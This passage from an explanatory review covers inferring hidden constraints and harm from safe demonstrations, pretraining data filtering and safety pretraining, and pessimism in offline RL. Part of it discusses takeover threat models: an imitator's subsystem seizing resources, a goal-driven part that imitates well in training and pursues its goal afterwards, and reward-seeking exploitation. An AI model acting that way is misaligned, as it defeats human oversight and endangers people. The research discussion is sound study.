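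Without a stopping rule, this formula forbids everything that nobody did, including the harmless detour around an empty walkway. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one limit at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. For the warehouse, the improvement is the average gain per trip in the logarithm of the probability. With $\beta$ at one unit per second, forbidding the direct route across an occupied walkway gains 0.40, and forbidding the detour around an empty one gains 0.016. The method would correctly forbid the dangerous route and allow the detour.

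The threshold can also make the method miss a danger. If people used the walkway on one trip in a hundred instead of one in ten, forbidding the dangerous act would gain only 0.04, and the method would stop before forbidding anything. Similarly, in Scobee and Sastry's test on a 9-by-9 grid, the method missed a forbidden diagonal move because the move led away from the goal, so its absence from 100 demonstrations was to be expected. If a harmful act would gain people nothing, its absence from their behavior isn't evidence that it is harmful.

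They also tested the method on sixteen volunteers, who walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle. The learner already had a reward fitted to people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden. The test is modest, but most of the evidence in this area does not involve people.

Most of these methods look for hard constraints, which an agent must never break, so they don't estimate how large the cost of breaking one is. Anwar and colleagues, who used neural networks to extend the approach to continuous movement, note that any positive cost will do for a hard constraint, and they assign a cost of 1. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) does estimate penalties, in a grid world where breaking a limit costs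 50 points. But its tests convert each estimate into a probability that a limit exists and score those probabilities, so they don't show how close the estimates came to 50. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) includes an assessment of safety in the expected reward, trading caution against paths that earn more but may include unsafe steps.

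### Inventing the options that experts declined

A learner trained only on safe demonstrations has no examples of what to avoid, so it has to generate some. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, borrow a technique for classifying data when only one of the two classes is labeled. They treat everything in the demonstrations as allowed. A controller then generates paths that earn more reward than the demonstrations, and each of these paths presumably contains at least one forbidden point. To guess which points are forbidden, the method selects those far from anywhere the demonstrators went. It then trains a classifier to separate them from the allowed points.

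In one simulated task, a robot had to infer a hidden speed limit from 30 demonstrations. It broke the limit on 3.5% of steps with this method and on 28.1% with the method of Anwar and colleagues. In another, a robot arm had to learn from ten demonstrations to avoid tall cylinders. The classifier caught 94% of the forbidden points, but only 48% of the points it marked as forbidden really were. As a result, the arm broke the limit on only about 0.5% of steps, but it also avoided a good deal of harmless space.

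A person has to set the distance threshold, which determines how much space the method forbids. At zero, the method forbids nearly everything the demonstrators didn't visit. Peng and Billard admit that the choice can be tricky, but they consider some such parameter unavoidable because infinitely many limits fit the same demonstrations.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) describes CF-KKT, a method that relies less on distance and more on what the experts would have gained by acting differently. KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions describe the best solution to a problem with limits. Roughly, if a small change would have improved an expert's result, some limit must have prevented it. The method trains a neural network to represent a limit that fits these conditions at the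 points the experts visited.

It also generates alternatives. From the safe demonstrations, it learns a model of how the robot moves. It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the expert's controls and predicts where the altered controls lead. Each alternative gets the score

$$J=\sum_{h=0}^{23}\gamma^{h}\,r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^{24}\,\hat V(x_{24}),$$

where $r$ is the known reward for being in state $x_h$ and using control $u_h$, $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.99 per step, and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come. If an alternative beats the score of the expert's own controls under the same model, the method treats it as a violation and trains the network to mark it as one.

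Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the expert is perfect and the model and value estimates are exact. If the better alternative had broken no limit, a perfect expert would have taken it.

In the warehouse, a planner might mistakenly choose a route through an occupied walkway because a world model trained on the log predicts a clean 10-second trip. CF-KKT would treat that prediction as a sign of a hidden limit, because the drivers could have saved those 4 seconds 100,000 times and never did.

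The assumptions don't hold exactly in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the generated alternatives against the true limits. They used five simulated robots, each with a limit on its speed, joints or position that the learner never saw. In every task, at least 92% of the chosen alternatives broke the limit at some point. For one robot, none broke it at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last, so a method that looked only one step ahead would have missed them.

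They then trained controllers that avoided whatever the network had marked. The table compares the results with ICSDICE, a 2024 method that learns from the same demonstrations plus recordings of agents that may have broken the limit.

| Simulated robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
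| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

*Steps out of 1,000 that broke the hidden limit, averaged over ten runs.*

Violations fell by between 35% and 97%. Results varied widely between runs, and the half-cheetah's improvement was only slightly larger than its standard error. The limit came from safe demonstrations alone, but the controllers also trained on the riskier recordings, minus the transitions that the network marked as unsafe.

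In four mazes, the researchers compared the learned limits directly with the true ones. For each method, they took the 15% of positions it rated most suspicious and divided their overlap with the true forbidden region by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. A planner using the learned maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in the forbidden region with CF-KKT, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE.

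The method needed both halves. When trained only on the generated alternatives, the network rejected every recorded movement it was tested on, and the robots earned little or no reward. This failure resembles the formula that forbids everything nobody did. Knowing which acts look suspicious isn't enough for a learner to tell which ones to forbid. When trained only on the optimality conditions, the network allowed too much in four of the five tasks.

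### The point of no return

A limit inferred in this way may also describe the states from which harm is inevitable, rather than the harm itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the failure set, the states where the accident has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, all the states from which the accident is inevitable. A forklift that needs 2.25 metres to stop and is 2 metres from a pedestrian who can't move hasn't touched anyone, but it is already in the tube.

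An expert who avoids accidents never enters the tube, because every path from there ends in one. So an expert who avoids only the accident behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube, and no number of safe demonstrations can tell the two apart. Qadri and colleagues go on to prove that an ideal version of the method recovers the tube. In their simplified case, the learner compares how often a free agent with no limits visits each state $s$ with how often the expert does:

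$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

The result is infinite in any state that the free agent visits and the expert never does. The proof requires either an expert who visits every safe state at least occasionally, or demonstrations of many tasks that together cover those states.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations each from an agile version and a sluggish one. The inferred regions resembled the computed tubes, and the sluggish car's was larger because it had to start turning earlier. A very agile vehicle's tube nearly matches the obstacle, which may explain why researchers who used agile systems thought they were recovering the obstacle itself.

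The tube is the more useful of the two for deciding when to brake. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) relies on the result to learn safety filters, which keep a controller away from states that it can't recover from. But a tube is specific to one vehicle. A planner that applied the forklift's tube to a hand truck, which stops almost at once, would keep the hand truck needlessly far from people.

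The inferred limit poses a more serious problem for a planner that has to weigh costs. The warehouse company's score adds 10,000 seconds for each injury, but the limit doesn't predict injuries, so the planner can't use it to apply that penalty. The limit only marks a region to stay out of, and it assigns an infinite cost to entering that region, whatever the drivers were protecting.

### What the experts wanted and what they knew

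All of these inferences depend on what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. The standard likelihood in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that the rewards are known and that every demonstration respects the limits. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of using an estimated reward instead. For the ant with the joint limit, violations rose from 15 steps in 1,000 with the true reward to 67 with the better of two learned rewards and 89 with the worse one. For the ant with the speed limit, the better learned reward did as well as the true one. In the warehouse, the 900,000 direct trips show that the drivers wanted to save time. If the log held only trips with an occupied walkway, the detours could equally mean that drivers liked the longer route for some other reason.

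The inference also assumes that the demonstrators were competent. Suppose one inattentive driver goes straight across an occupied walkway once, and the other 100,000 trips are detours. The logistic model at one unit per second now gives 15.5 seconds as its best estimate of the hidden cost, because it treats the lapse as a deliberate choice. Scobee and Sastry's method would drop the limit altogether, since a single violation rules it out. Chou and colleagues allowed for imperfect human drivers in a simulator by treating paths that cost over 10% less than the driver's as certainly forbidden, and giving paths closer to the driver's cost a lower probability of being forbidden. This experiment had the largest error of any they ran. Most of the other demonstrators in these studies were programs that already knew the limit, which makes the task easier than learning from people in a warehouse.

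Even careful drivers reveal only what they believe and care about. Drivers who wrongly think the walkway is dangerous would leave the same log as drivers who are right. If the drivers care about being fired and not about the pedestrian, the inferred cost reflects how much they value their jobs. And if an act harms people in a way drivers don't notice, such as exhaust fumes drifting into an office, nobody will take a detour to avoid it.

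A learner also can't tell from the detours whether drivers are avoiding harm, obeying a rule or following a custom. Scobee and Sastry's example of constraints is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because its engine is too weak. Their method treats the two alike. The warehouse drivers might make detours because people could get hurt, because the company fines anyone who crosses, or because cutting in front of people is rude. All three reasons would produce the same log, so the log can't change the relative odds that the learner's prior gave them. If the company announced that it had abolished the fine, a planner that had attributed the detours to the fine would stop going around people, even if that meant hitting them.

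Finally, an act may be missing from the data because nobody thought of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that none of the drivers thought of the act. If it has no hidden cost, the chance that it never appears in the log is at least 10%, however many trips the log contains. Its absence can therefore raise the odds of a hidden cost by a factor of ten at most. The warehouse drivers knew about the direct route, since they used it whenever the walkway was empty. But a planner that searches through thousands of manoeuvres will find many that no driver considered, such as reversing across the walkway with the load raised, and their absence from the log is weak evidence of danger.

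## What language models know about harm when harmful text is removed

A language model can learn what an injury does to someone from written accounts, even though its data contain no recording of one. This is more direct than inferring the harm from what drivers avoid. Ordinary text includes accident reports, obituaries, court judgments and letters from people who lost a relative.

### Learning costs from testimony

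A single injury report could change the warehouse planner's choice. Earlier, the planner gave the dangerous world a probability of 1 in 10,000 and drove at the pedestrian. If it then reads that a forklift broke someone's legs on a similar walkway, and such a report is 100 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the harmless one, the probability rises to about 1 in 100. The expected cost of driving straight rises from 10.5 seconds to about 60, so the planner goes round. The report also describes the injury, which the planner could never learn about from the drivers' detours.

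Written accounts have the opposite bias to the warehouse log, since newspapers report crashes and ignore the many more crossings that go well. A model that learned injury rates from the news would probably overestimate them, which is safer than underestimating them when a planner is deciding whether to take a 4-second detour.

Ordinary training text contains a great deal of harmful text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to rate documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) across 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a public collection of training text. Documents rated 3 or above made up 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the total, roughly the length of 200,000 books. Much writing about injury, such as first-aid advice, would presumably rate lower and so isn't counted.

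Language models learned people's judgements of acts from such text years ago. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) examined how BERT, an early language model, represents phrases that describe actions. The phrases differed mainly along an axis from things people consider wrong to things they consider right. The researchers used positions on this axis as a moral score, which also worked for more complex actions that they hadn't used to find the axis.

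Step 3 of the argument therefore fails for ordinary language models. Filtering the training data makes it partly true, so experiments with filtered text are the closest thing to a direct test.

### Training on only the safest text

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the data, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse harmful requests.

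Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, varied the pretraining text of models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their main comparison worked as follows:

1. They rated documents from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. Two classifiers rated each document and the higher rating counted, so that fewer harmful documents slipped through.
2. They pretrained one model on the raw text, one on only the documents rated 0, and three on mixtures that put the harmful material back in altered form.
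3. They gave every model the same post-training, in which about a tenth of the examples concerned safety.
4. They trained every model a little further on school mathematics problems.
5. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for harmful help that a model complies with.

The mathematics problems are unrelated to harm, but training on them erodes refusals that a model has learned only superficially. The researchers needed this step to tell the models apart, because all of the models refused almost everything right after post-training.

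| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of documents rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on documents rated 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus explanations of why the acts are harmful | 20.0% |

*Share of harmful requests that each model complied with after the mathematics training.*

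The rewritten versions keep the facts and add context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened. For the refusals, the researchers turned the worst documents into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines, gives the reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles with a moral lesson.

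The second row is the best evidence for the argument from language models. Removing the harmful text made the model more willing to help with harm. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no experience of unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them, and they warn that removing risk doesn't necessarily make a model robust.

This result falls far short of showing that the model had no reason against harmful acts. The model that had read only the safest text still refused 56% of the harmful requests after its mathematics training. It had also seen refusals in post-training, so it had learned something about which requests to turn down. The 5-point gap is also modest. *Deep Ignorance* reports further tests on models from this project, in which the filtered versions did not consistently withstand retraining better than unfiltered ones. That fits the view that filtering this kind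 of text gives little protection, but it does not support the stronger view that filtering reliably does damage.

The moral articles lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten documents when measured from the safest-text model, although Maini and colleagues credit the articles with the largest gain. Each step also builds on the previous one, and the rewritten documents and refusals already explain why things are harmful. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the costs of harm and how much from practice at refusing, or whether explanations change a model's motives.

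### Why a model may need bad examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give a possible mechanism for the result in that second row. A neural network tends to represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. When it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. For a concept $i$, whose direction $v_i$ has length 1, they measure the overlap as

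$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

This "entanglement" is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

The first experiment used tiny networks that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions. Entanglement settled at around 0.8, above the lower bound of 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank with more examples.

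A concept is hard to adjust on its own when its direction in the model overlaps with another concept's. If a warehouse model's direction for "person in the way" nearly coincided with its direction for "busy shift", engineers who made the model more careful around people would also make it more careful on busy shifts.

They then tested the idea on language models with about a billion parameters. Every model trained on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text. They added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in steps of 5 percentage points, without removing any of the clean text. They trained each mixture twice.

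To see what the models had learned about toxic language, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from each model's internal activity whether a statement was toxic. They used 8,960 statements that people had labelled. The probes were more accurate in the model trained on the most forum text, by an average of about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. That model also had more components in which the probe was very accurate, which mattered more for the researchers' purposes.

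Without steering, models trained on forum text produced more toxic writing. The researchers steered a model as it wrote by shifting the activity of its 30 best-scoring components away from toxicity. Steering worked better on models trained on some forum text, and their output became less toxic than that of the steered clean model. With too much forum text, the toxicity rose again.

This supports the claim that bad examples help a model control its behavior, but probes on the clean model were, on average, only about one point less accurate. Either clean web text still contains enough unpleasantness to teach the concept of toxicity, or a model can learn most of the concept from other material. The labels came from outside the model, so an accurate probe shows only that the information can be extracted from it. Toxic language is also a narrow kind of harm, and a model could be excellent at spotting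 insults without having learned that a forklift can crush a foot.

### Facts that stay missing

Filtering looks much more effective when the target is a specialised subject. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which was about 8.4% of the documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on harmless questions used as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

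Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no apparent loss in unrelated subjects.

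The ignorance was also hard to reverse. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with 305 million tokens of text on the subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. Further training on an unrelated collection of text restored none of the knowledge, although Maini and colleagues had found that unrelated training was enough to weaken their models' refusals.

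However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. By the same logic, a planner that had never read an accident report could still use one if someone gave it the report at the start of a shift.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from training data as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. They filtered individual tokens, so a history article could lose a sentence about a disease and keep the rest. A classifier marked the medical tokens. One version of the method ignored the model's predictions of those tokens during training, and another also replaced the tokens with a blank placeholder. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

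Researchers measured the loss of medical knowledge by estimating how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model with blanked-out tokens, it took about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model. When whole documents were removed instead, it took about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", but their results in subjects outside biology and medicine held up.

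*DETER* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about calling filtered knowledge "missing". In its experiments, also on medicine, the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after only 100,000 tokens of further training. That is about the length of a short novel, too little to teach anyone medicine. The model may have kept much of the surrounding knowledge, or it may have mainly learned the style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to questions, a more demanding measure, and its models withstood far more training. The two findings could both be right, but a model that is bad at a subject today may need only a little more training to become decent at it.

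### Facts and tendencies

Filtering removed knowledge of biology thoroughly but did little or nothing for refusals. *Deep Ignorance* notes that its results conflict with Maini's and Li's and proposes an explanation. Precise facts, such as those of a technical field, come from a small part of the training text, so removing that part removes the facts. General tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, need no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire them from almost any text. For these tendencies, the paper suggests, a model may have to understand bad behaviour in order to resist it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern, in which filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

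This conjecture fits several experiments after the fact, but no one has yet tested it by filtering facts and tendencies in the same model under the same conditions. It also needs some qualification, because data can shift tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models on questions that offer an AI system the chance to act badly. The unfiltered model chose badly 45% of the time on one set of questions. Adding made-up documents about well-behaved AI systems, amounting to about 1% of the training text, cut the rate to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. Removing text about AI from the pretraining data also lowered the rate, but by far less than adding the good examples did.

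The fact that matters in the warehouse, that driving at people hurts them, is hardly specialised. Crime novels, traffic laws, insurance forms and parents' warnings to children near roads all depend on it, so a filter that removed all such text would remove a large part of what people have written. A rare interaction between two drugs, by contrast, might appear in only a handful of documents, and a filter aimed at poisons could easily remove all of them. The argument about normal events is therefore much more plausible for specialised harms than for being hit by a forklift.

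### A small world without bad outcomes

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes in which they could remove every bad outcome. They decided which drug causes which outcome and which outcomes count as unsafe, then wrote these links as ordinary sentences. Some sentences run forward from drug to outcome, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which is a useful warning. Others run in reverse from outcome to drug, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B", which the researchers treat as harmful because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure.

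Researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text. When they removed only the harmful reverse sentences, the model still learned to produce them by reversing the warnings, and after some harmless further training it gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. When they instead rewrote the reverse sentences to include a remark about danger, the rate was higher, at 62.0%.

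When the researchers also removed the warnings, so that no unsafe outcome appeared anywhere, harmful answers fell almost to zero. But accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%, which they attribute to the loss of useful knowledge. Questions about dangerous side effects count as legitimate in this world, so if the test included them, a model that had never read about an unsafe outcome had no way to get them right.

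Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to the premise of the argument, and its results support the narrow reading of step 2 fairly well. A model that has never read that drug B damages the heart can't help a poisoner or warn a patient, because the researchers assigned the effects themselves and nothing else in the text indicates the danger. Real harms can usually be inferred from other information. A pharmacologist may suspect that an untested drug is harmful because of its chemistry, and anyone who knows what a forklift weighs can guess what it would do to a foot.

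### When to introduce the warnings

If warnings help, developers have to decide when a model should read them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier safety experiments, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten documents and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The models read only safe text until these were introduced.

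Right after pretraining, with standard text generation, the model that never received safety material was the least safe, and the models that began receiving it 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a model may absorb warnings more deeply once it has a general grasp of language and the world. The models that started earlier also read more safety material in total, but the amount can't fully explain the results, because the model that read the most wasn't the safest.

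The capability tests slightly support the distinction between facts and tendencies. Average scores on seven standard tests barely changed with the timing of the warnings, at 37.2% for the model given warnings from the start and 36.1% for the model given none, which was trained on safe text throughout. On trivia questions alone, though, the first scored 12.7% and the second 6.0%. The second model could reason about as well as the others, but it seems to have picked up fewer facts.

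Minder and colleagues got a different answer about timing with another kind of warning. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, each commenting on the preceding text in light of a written set of values. They then tested the models on dilemmas unlike anything in training, such as whether an AI system should report faked results from a trial of a life-saving drug. For models with 3 billion parameters, reflections throughout pretraining lowered the rate of risky choices by 19 percentage points compared with reflections only at the end. For smaller models with less training, the gap was only about 4 points.

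For refusals, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found something similar with safety text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. The model's refusals held up better afterwards than those of a model trained on ordinary web text in the same window. On one set of harmful requests, its erosion score was 35.7, compared with 51.2 for the other model, and a single pass through the safety text produced most of the gain.

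Li, Tang and colleagues used much shorter warnings. After every hundred words or so of pretraining text, they inserted a verdict that marked the text safe or unsafe and named the type of harm. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model given such verdicts only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. A label such as "violent" doesn't describe who would get hurt or how badly, just as the warehouse rulebook forbids crossing an occupied walkway but includes no reason.

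### Refusing and predicting

Most of these experiments count refusals, but a model can refuse without predicting any harmful consequences. For example, Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens knew almost no medicine, but it refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.

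Their explanation is that the model only had to notice that the words were unfamiliar. In support, they found that the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model did, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Noticing unfamiliar words wouldn't work for toxic language, because the individual words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

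The reflection experiments showed that a model can also choose well without refusing. When Minder and colleagues disabled the refusals of their finished models, the models that had read reflections throughout pretraining complied with harmful requests like the rest, but still made the best choices in the dilemmas. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning, similarly argues that a model can look safe because it refuses, and then fail when it has to weigh one harm against another, as in deciding which patient to treat first.

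A model that declined every question involving forklifts and pedestrians would get a perfect score on a refusal test, but it would be no use to the warehouse planner, which needs an estimate for each of two routes. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to ask a filtered model what is likely to happen to the person on the walkway, and compare its estimate with that of a model trained on everything. The dilemmas come closer to this than the refusal tests do. On the dilemmas, removing the harmful documents brought no improvement, and both the filtered and unfiltered models gave top priority to learning and creativity.

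These results may also not hold for the most capable models. The models tested have between 61 million and 7 billion parameters, and several effects changed with size. Larger models benefited more from early reflections, but token filtering also did more damage to their medical knowledge. On the other hand, a more capable model should be better at combining scattered facts, as in the experiments on out-of-context reasoning, and might reconstruct more of what a filter removed.

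### What filters leave behind

No filter removes everything it should. If the classifier in the reflection experiments missed one harmful document in ten, about 2.8 billion tokens of harmful text would remain in a collection of 500 billion. That is slightly more than the entire training text of the artificial drug world. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but they would lose more useful text.

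Classifiers' judgments of what counts as harmful also differ from people's. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators reviewed sentences that such filters keep or remove. Filters might keep advertisements for cannabis sweets, which annotators read as invitations to drug use, and remove practical health information for people with a particular condition. Removing health information matters more to the argument than it seems, because advice on living with an injury is the sort of text from which a model can learn how the injury affects people.

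Even a filter that removed every harmful text would leave text from which a model can piece together an idea of harm. Similarly, the image models of Friedrich and colleagues produced violent pictures even though their training data contained no flagged images. A model may need very little text to learn something its developers thought they had left out. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases.

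## Acting cautiously when the cost is unknown

A planner may never learn why an act is harmful, either because a filter removed the relevant facts or because nobody has noticed the harm yet. It can still avoid the act if it treats missing data as a reason for doubt. An imitator can avoid the act more simply, by doing only what the people in its data did.

### Copying people and searching for better plans

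By the rule of three, the warehouse drivers would probably drive straight at people fewer than 3 times in 100,000 chances. A model that imitates them well would do it about as rarely, but a planner trained on the same log could do it every time.

The difference comes from the search, because reinforcement learning trains a system to look for the acts that earn the most reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a system searching with a learned model of the world tends to find the places where the model is wrong.

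In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter apply this contrast to human extinction. They argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and its training pushes it towards good imitation.

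Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the rest. One, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires decisions about what to compute, so some part of the system might pursue accuracy as a goal and could best do so by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever had effects inside the computation. A model in which its decisions affect only the computation fits all its experience and is simpler than one that includes the outside world, so the part would have no reason to make plans for the outside world.

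This reply assumes that a system won't infer effects it has never observed, the same limitation that makes the forklift planner dangerous. The experiments on out-of-context reasoning give some reason to doubt this assumption, since a model that has read about computers might work out that it runs on one. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator must know a lot about the planet, but they argue that linking this knowledge to its own possible acts would add complexity without improving its fit to its data.

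The researcher David Krueger also objects that the imitator may learn "do this optimally" instead of "do this as a human would", because the first idea is simpler. Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler idea doesn't fit the data, since no human has ever taken over the world just to be sure of finishing a task. They argue that a system clever enough to take over the world could tell the two ideas apart.

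Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that a part of the system with its own goal might imitate well during training, so that training leaves it alone, and pursue the goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this part would only approve the output of whatever part does the imitating, and that training would keep adjusting it towards something more useful without it being able to stop this. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive.

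Their argument covers systems that only imitate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect such a system to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. Developers who want a more capable system often start with an imitator, train it further to earn reward, and penalise it for straying too far from its original behaviour.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how that safeguard can fail. For any theory of how the demonstrators behave, there is a second theory that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and after that predicts the pursuit of reward regardless of the consequences. No amount of data from before that event can separate the two, for the same reason that the warehouse log can't separate the harmless world from the dangerous one. If the second theory takes 20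 more bits to describe, an ideal imitator that prefers short descriptions always gives it at least $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the first theory's weight.

A millionth is harmless in an imitator, but a system that searches for reward can amplify it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the total penalty for following the twin depends on the length of the twin's description, not on how much the imitator has seen. When they trained a language model, Mixtral, this way, it exploited simple behaviours that the imitator had not fully ruled out. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though nobody yet has a practical version to test. The proposal builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which gave the first error bounds for an imitator that can't start again after a mistake.

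### Overestimation and pessimism

The forklift planner has to learn from a fixed log, which is called offline reinforcement learning. A system that could experiment would soon correct its estimate of an overrated act by trying it. Without that correction, an offline system can end up confidently choosing acts that its data hardly cover, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

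The usual cure is pessimism, the rule of scoring an act worse the less the data say about it. In a standard version, the score for act $a$ in a given situation is

$$\text{score}(a)=\hat Q(a)-\Gamma(a),\qquad \hat Q(a)=\hat r(a)+\hat v(a).$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the estimated immediate reward, $\hat v(a)$ is the estimated value of what comes next, and $\Gamma(a)$ is a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of those estimates. When the score is a cost, as in the warehouse, the system adds the penalty instead.

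A short calculation for a single decision shows why this works. Suppose each estimate $\hat Q(a)$, before the penalty, lies within $\Gamma(a)$ of the true score $Q(a)$. If the system picks the act $a$ with the highest value of $\hat Q-\Gamma$, then for any other act $a'$

$$Q(a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(a)-\Gamma(a)\;\ge\;\hat Q(a')-\Gamma(a')\;\ge\;Q(a')-2\Gamma(a').$$

The chosen act is therefore at most $2\Gamma(a')$ worse than $a'$, however uncertain the other acts are. In the warehouse, $a'$ can be the detour, which the log covers well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the general result that a pessimistic learner can compete with any way of acting that the data cover well. The log therefore no longer has to contain every act the planner might consider, only a good one.

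If situations recur exactly, the penalty can be based on a simple count of recorded trips. Suppose it is 1,000 seconds divided by the square root of that count, up to a maximum of 10,000 seconds, which also applies when the count is zero. Going round an occupied walkway then takes 14 seconds plus a 3.2-second penalty, and driving straight at one takes a predicted 10 seconds plus a 10,000-second penalty, so the planner goes round without having learned anything about injuries.

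However, the log also has no cases of anyone going around an empty walkway, so that detour gets the same 10,000-second penalty even though it is safe.

### Five networks and a forklift

Counting doesn't work for a planner that sees through cameras, since no two images are identical. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points or on different samples of it. They should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formulas, in which $\hat f_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ out of $M$:

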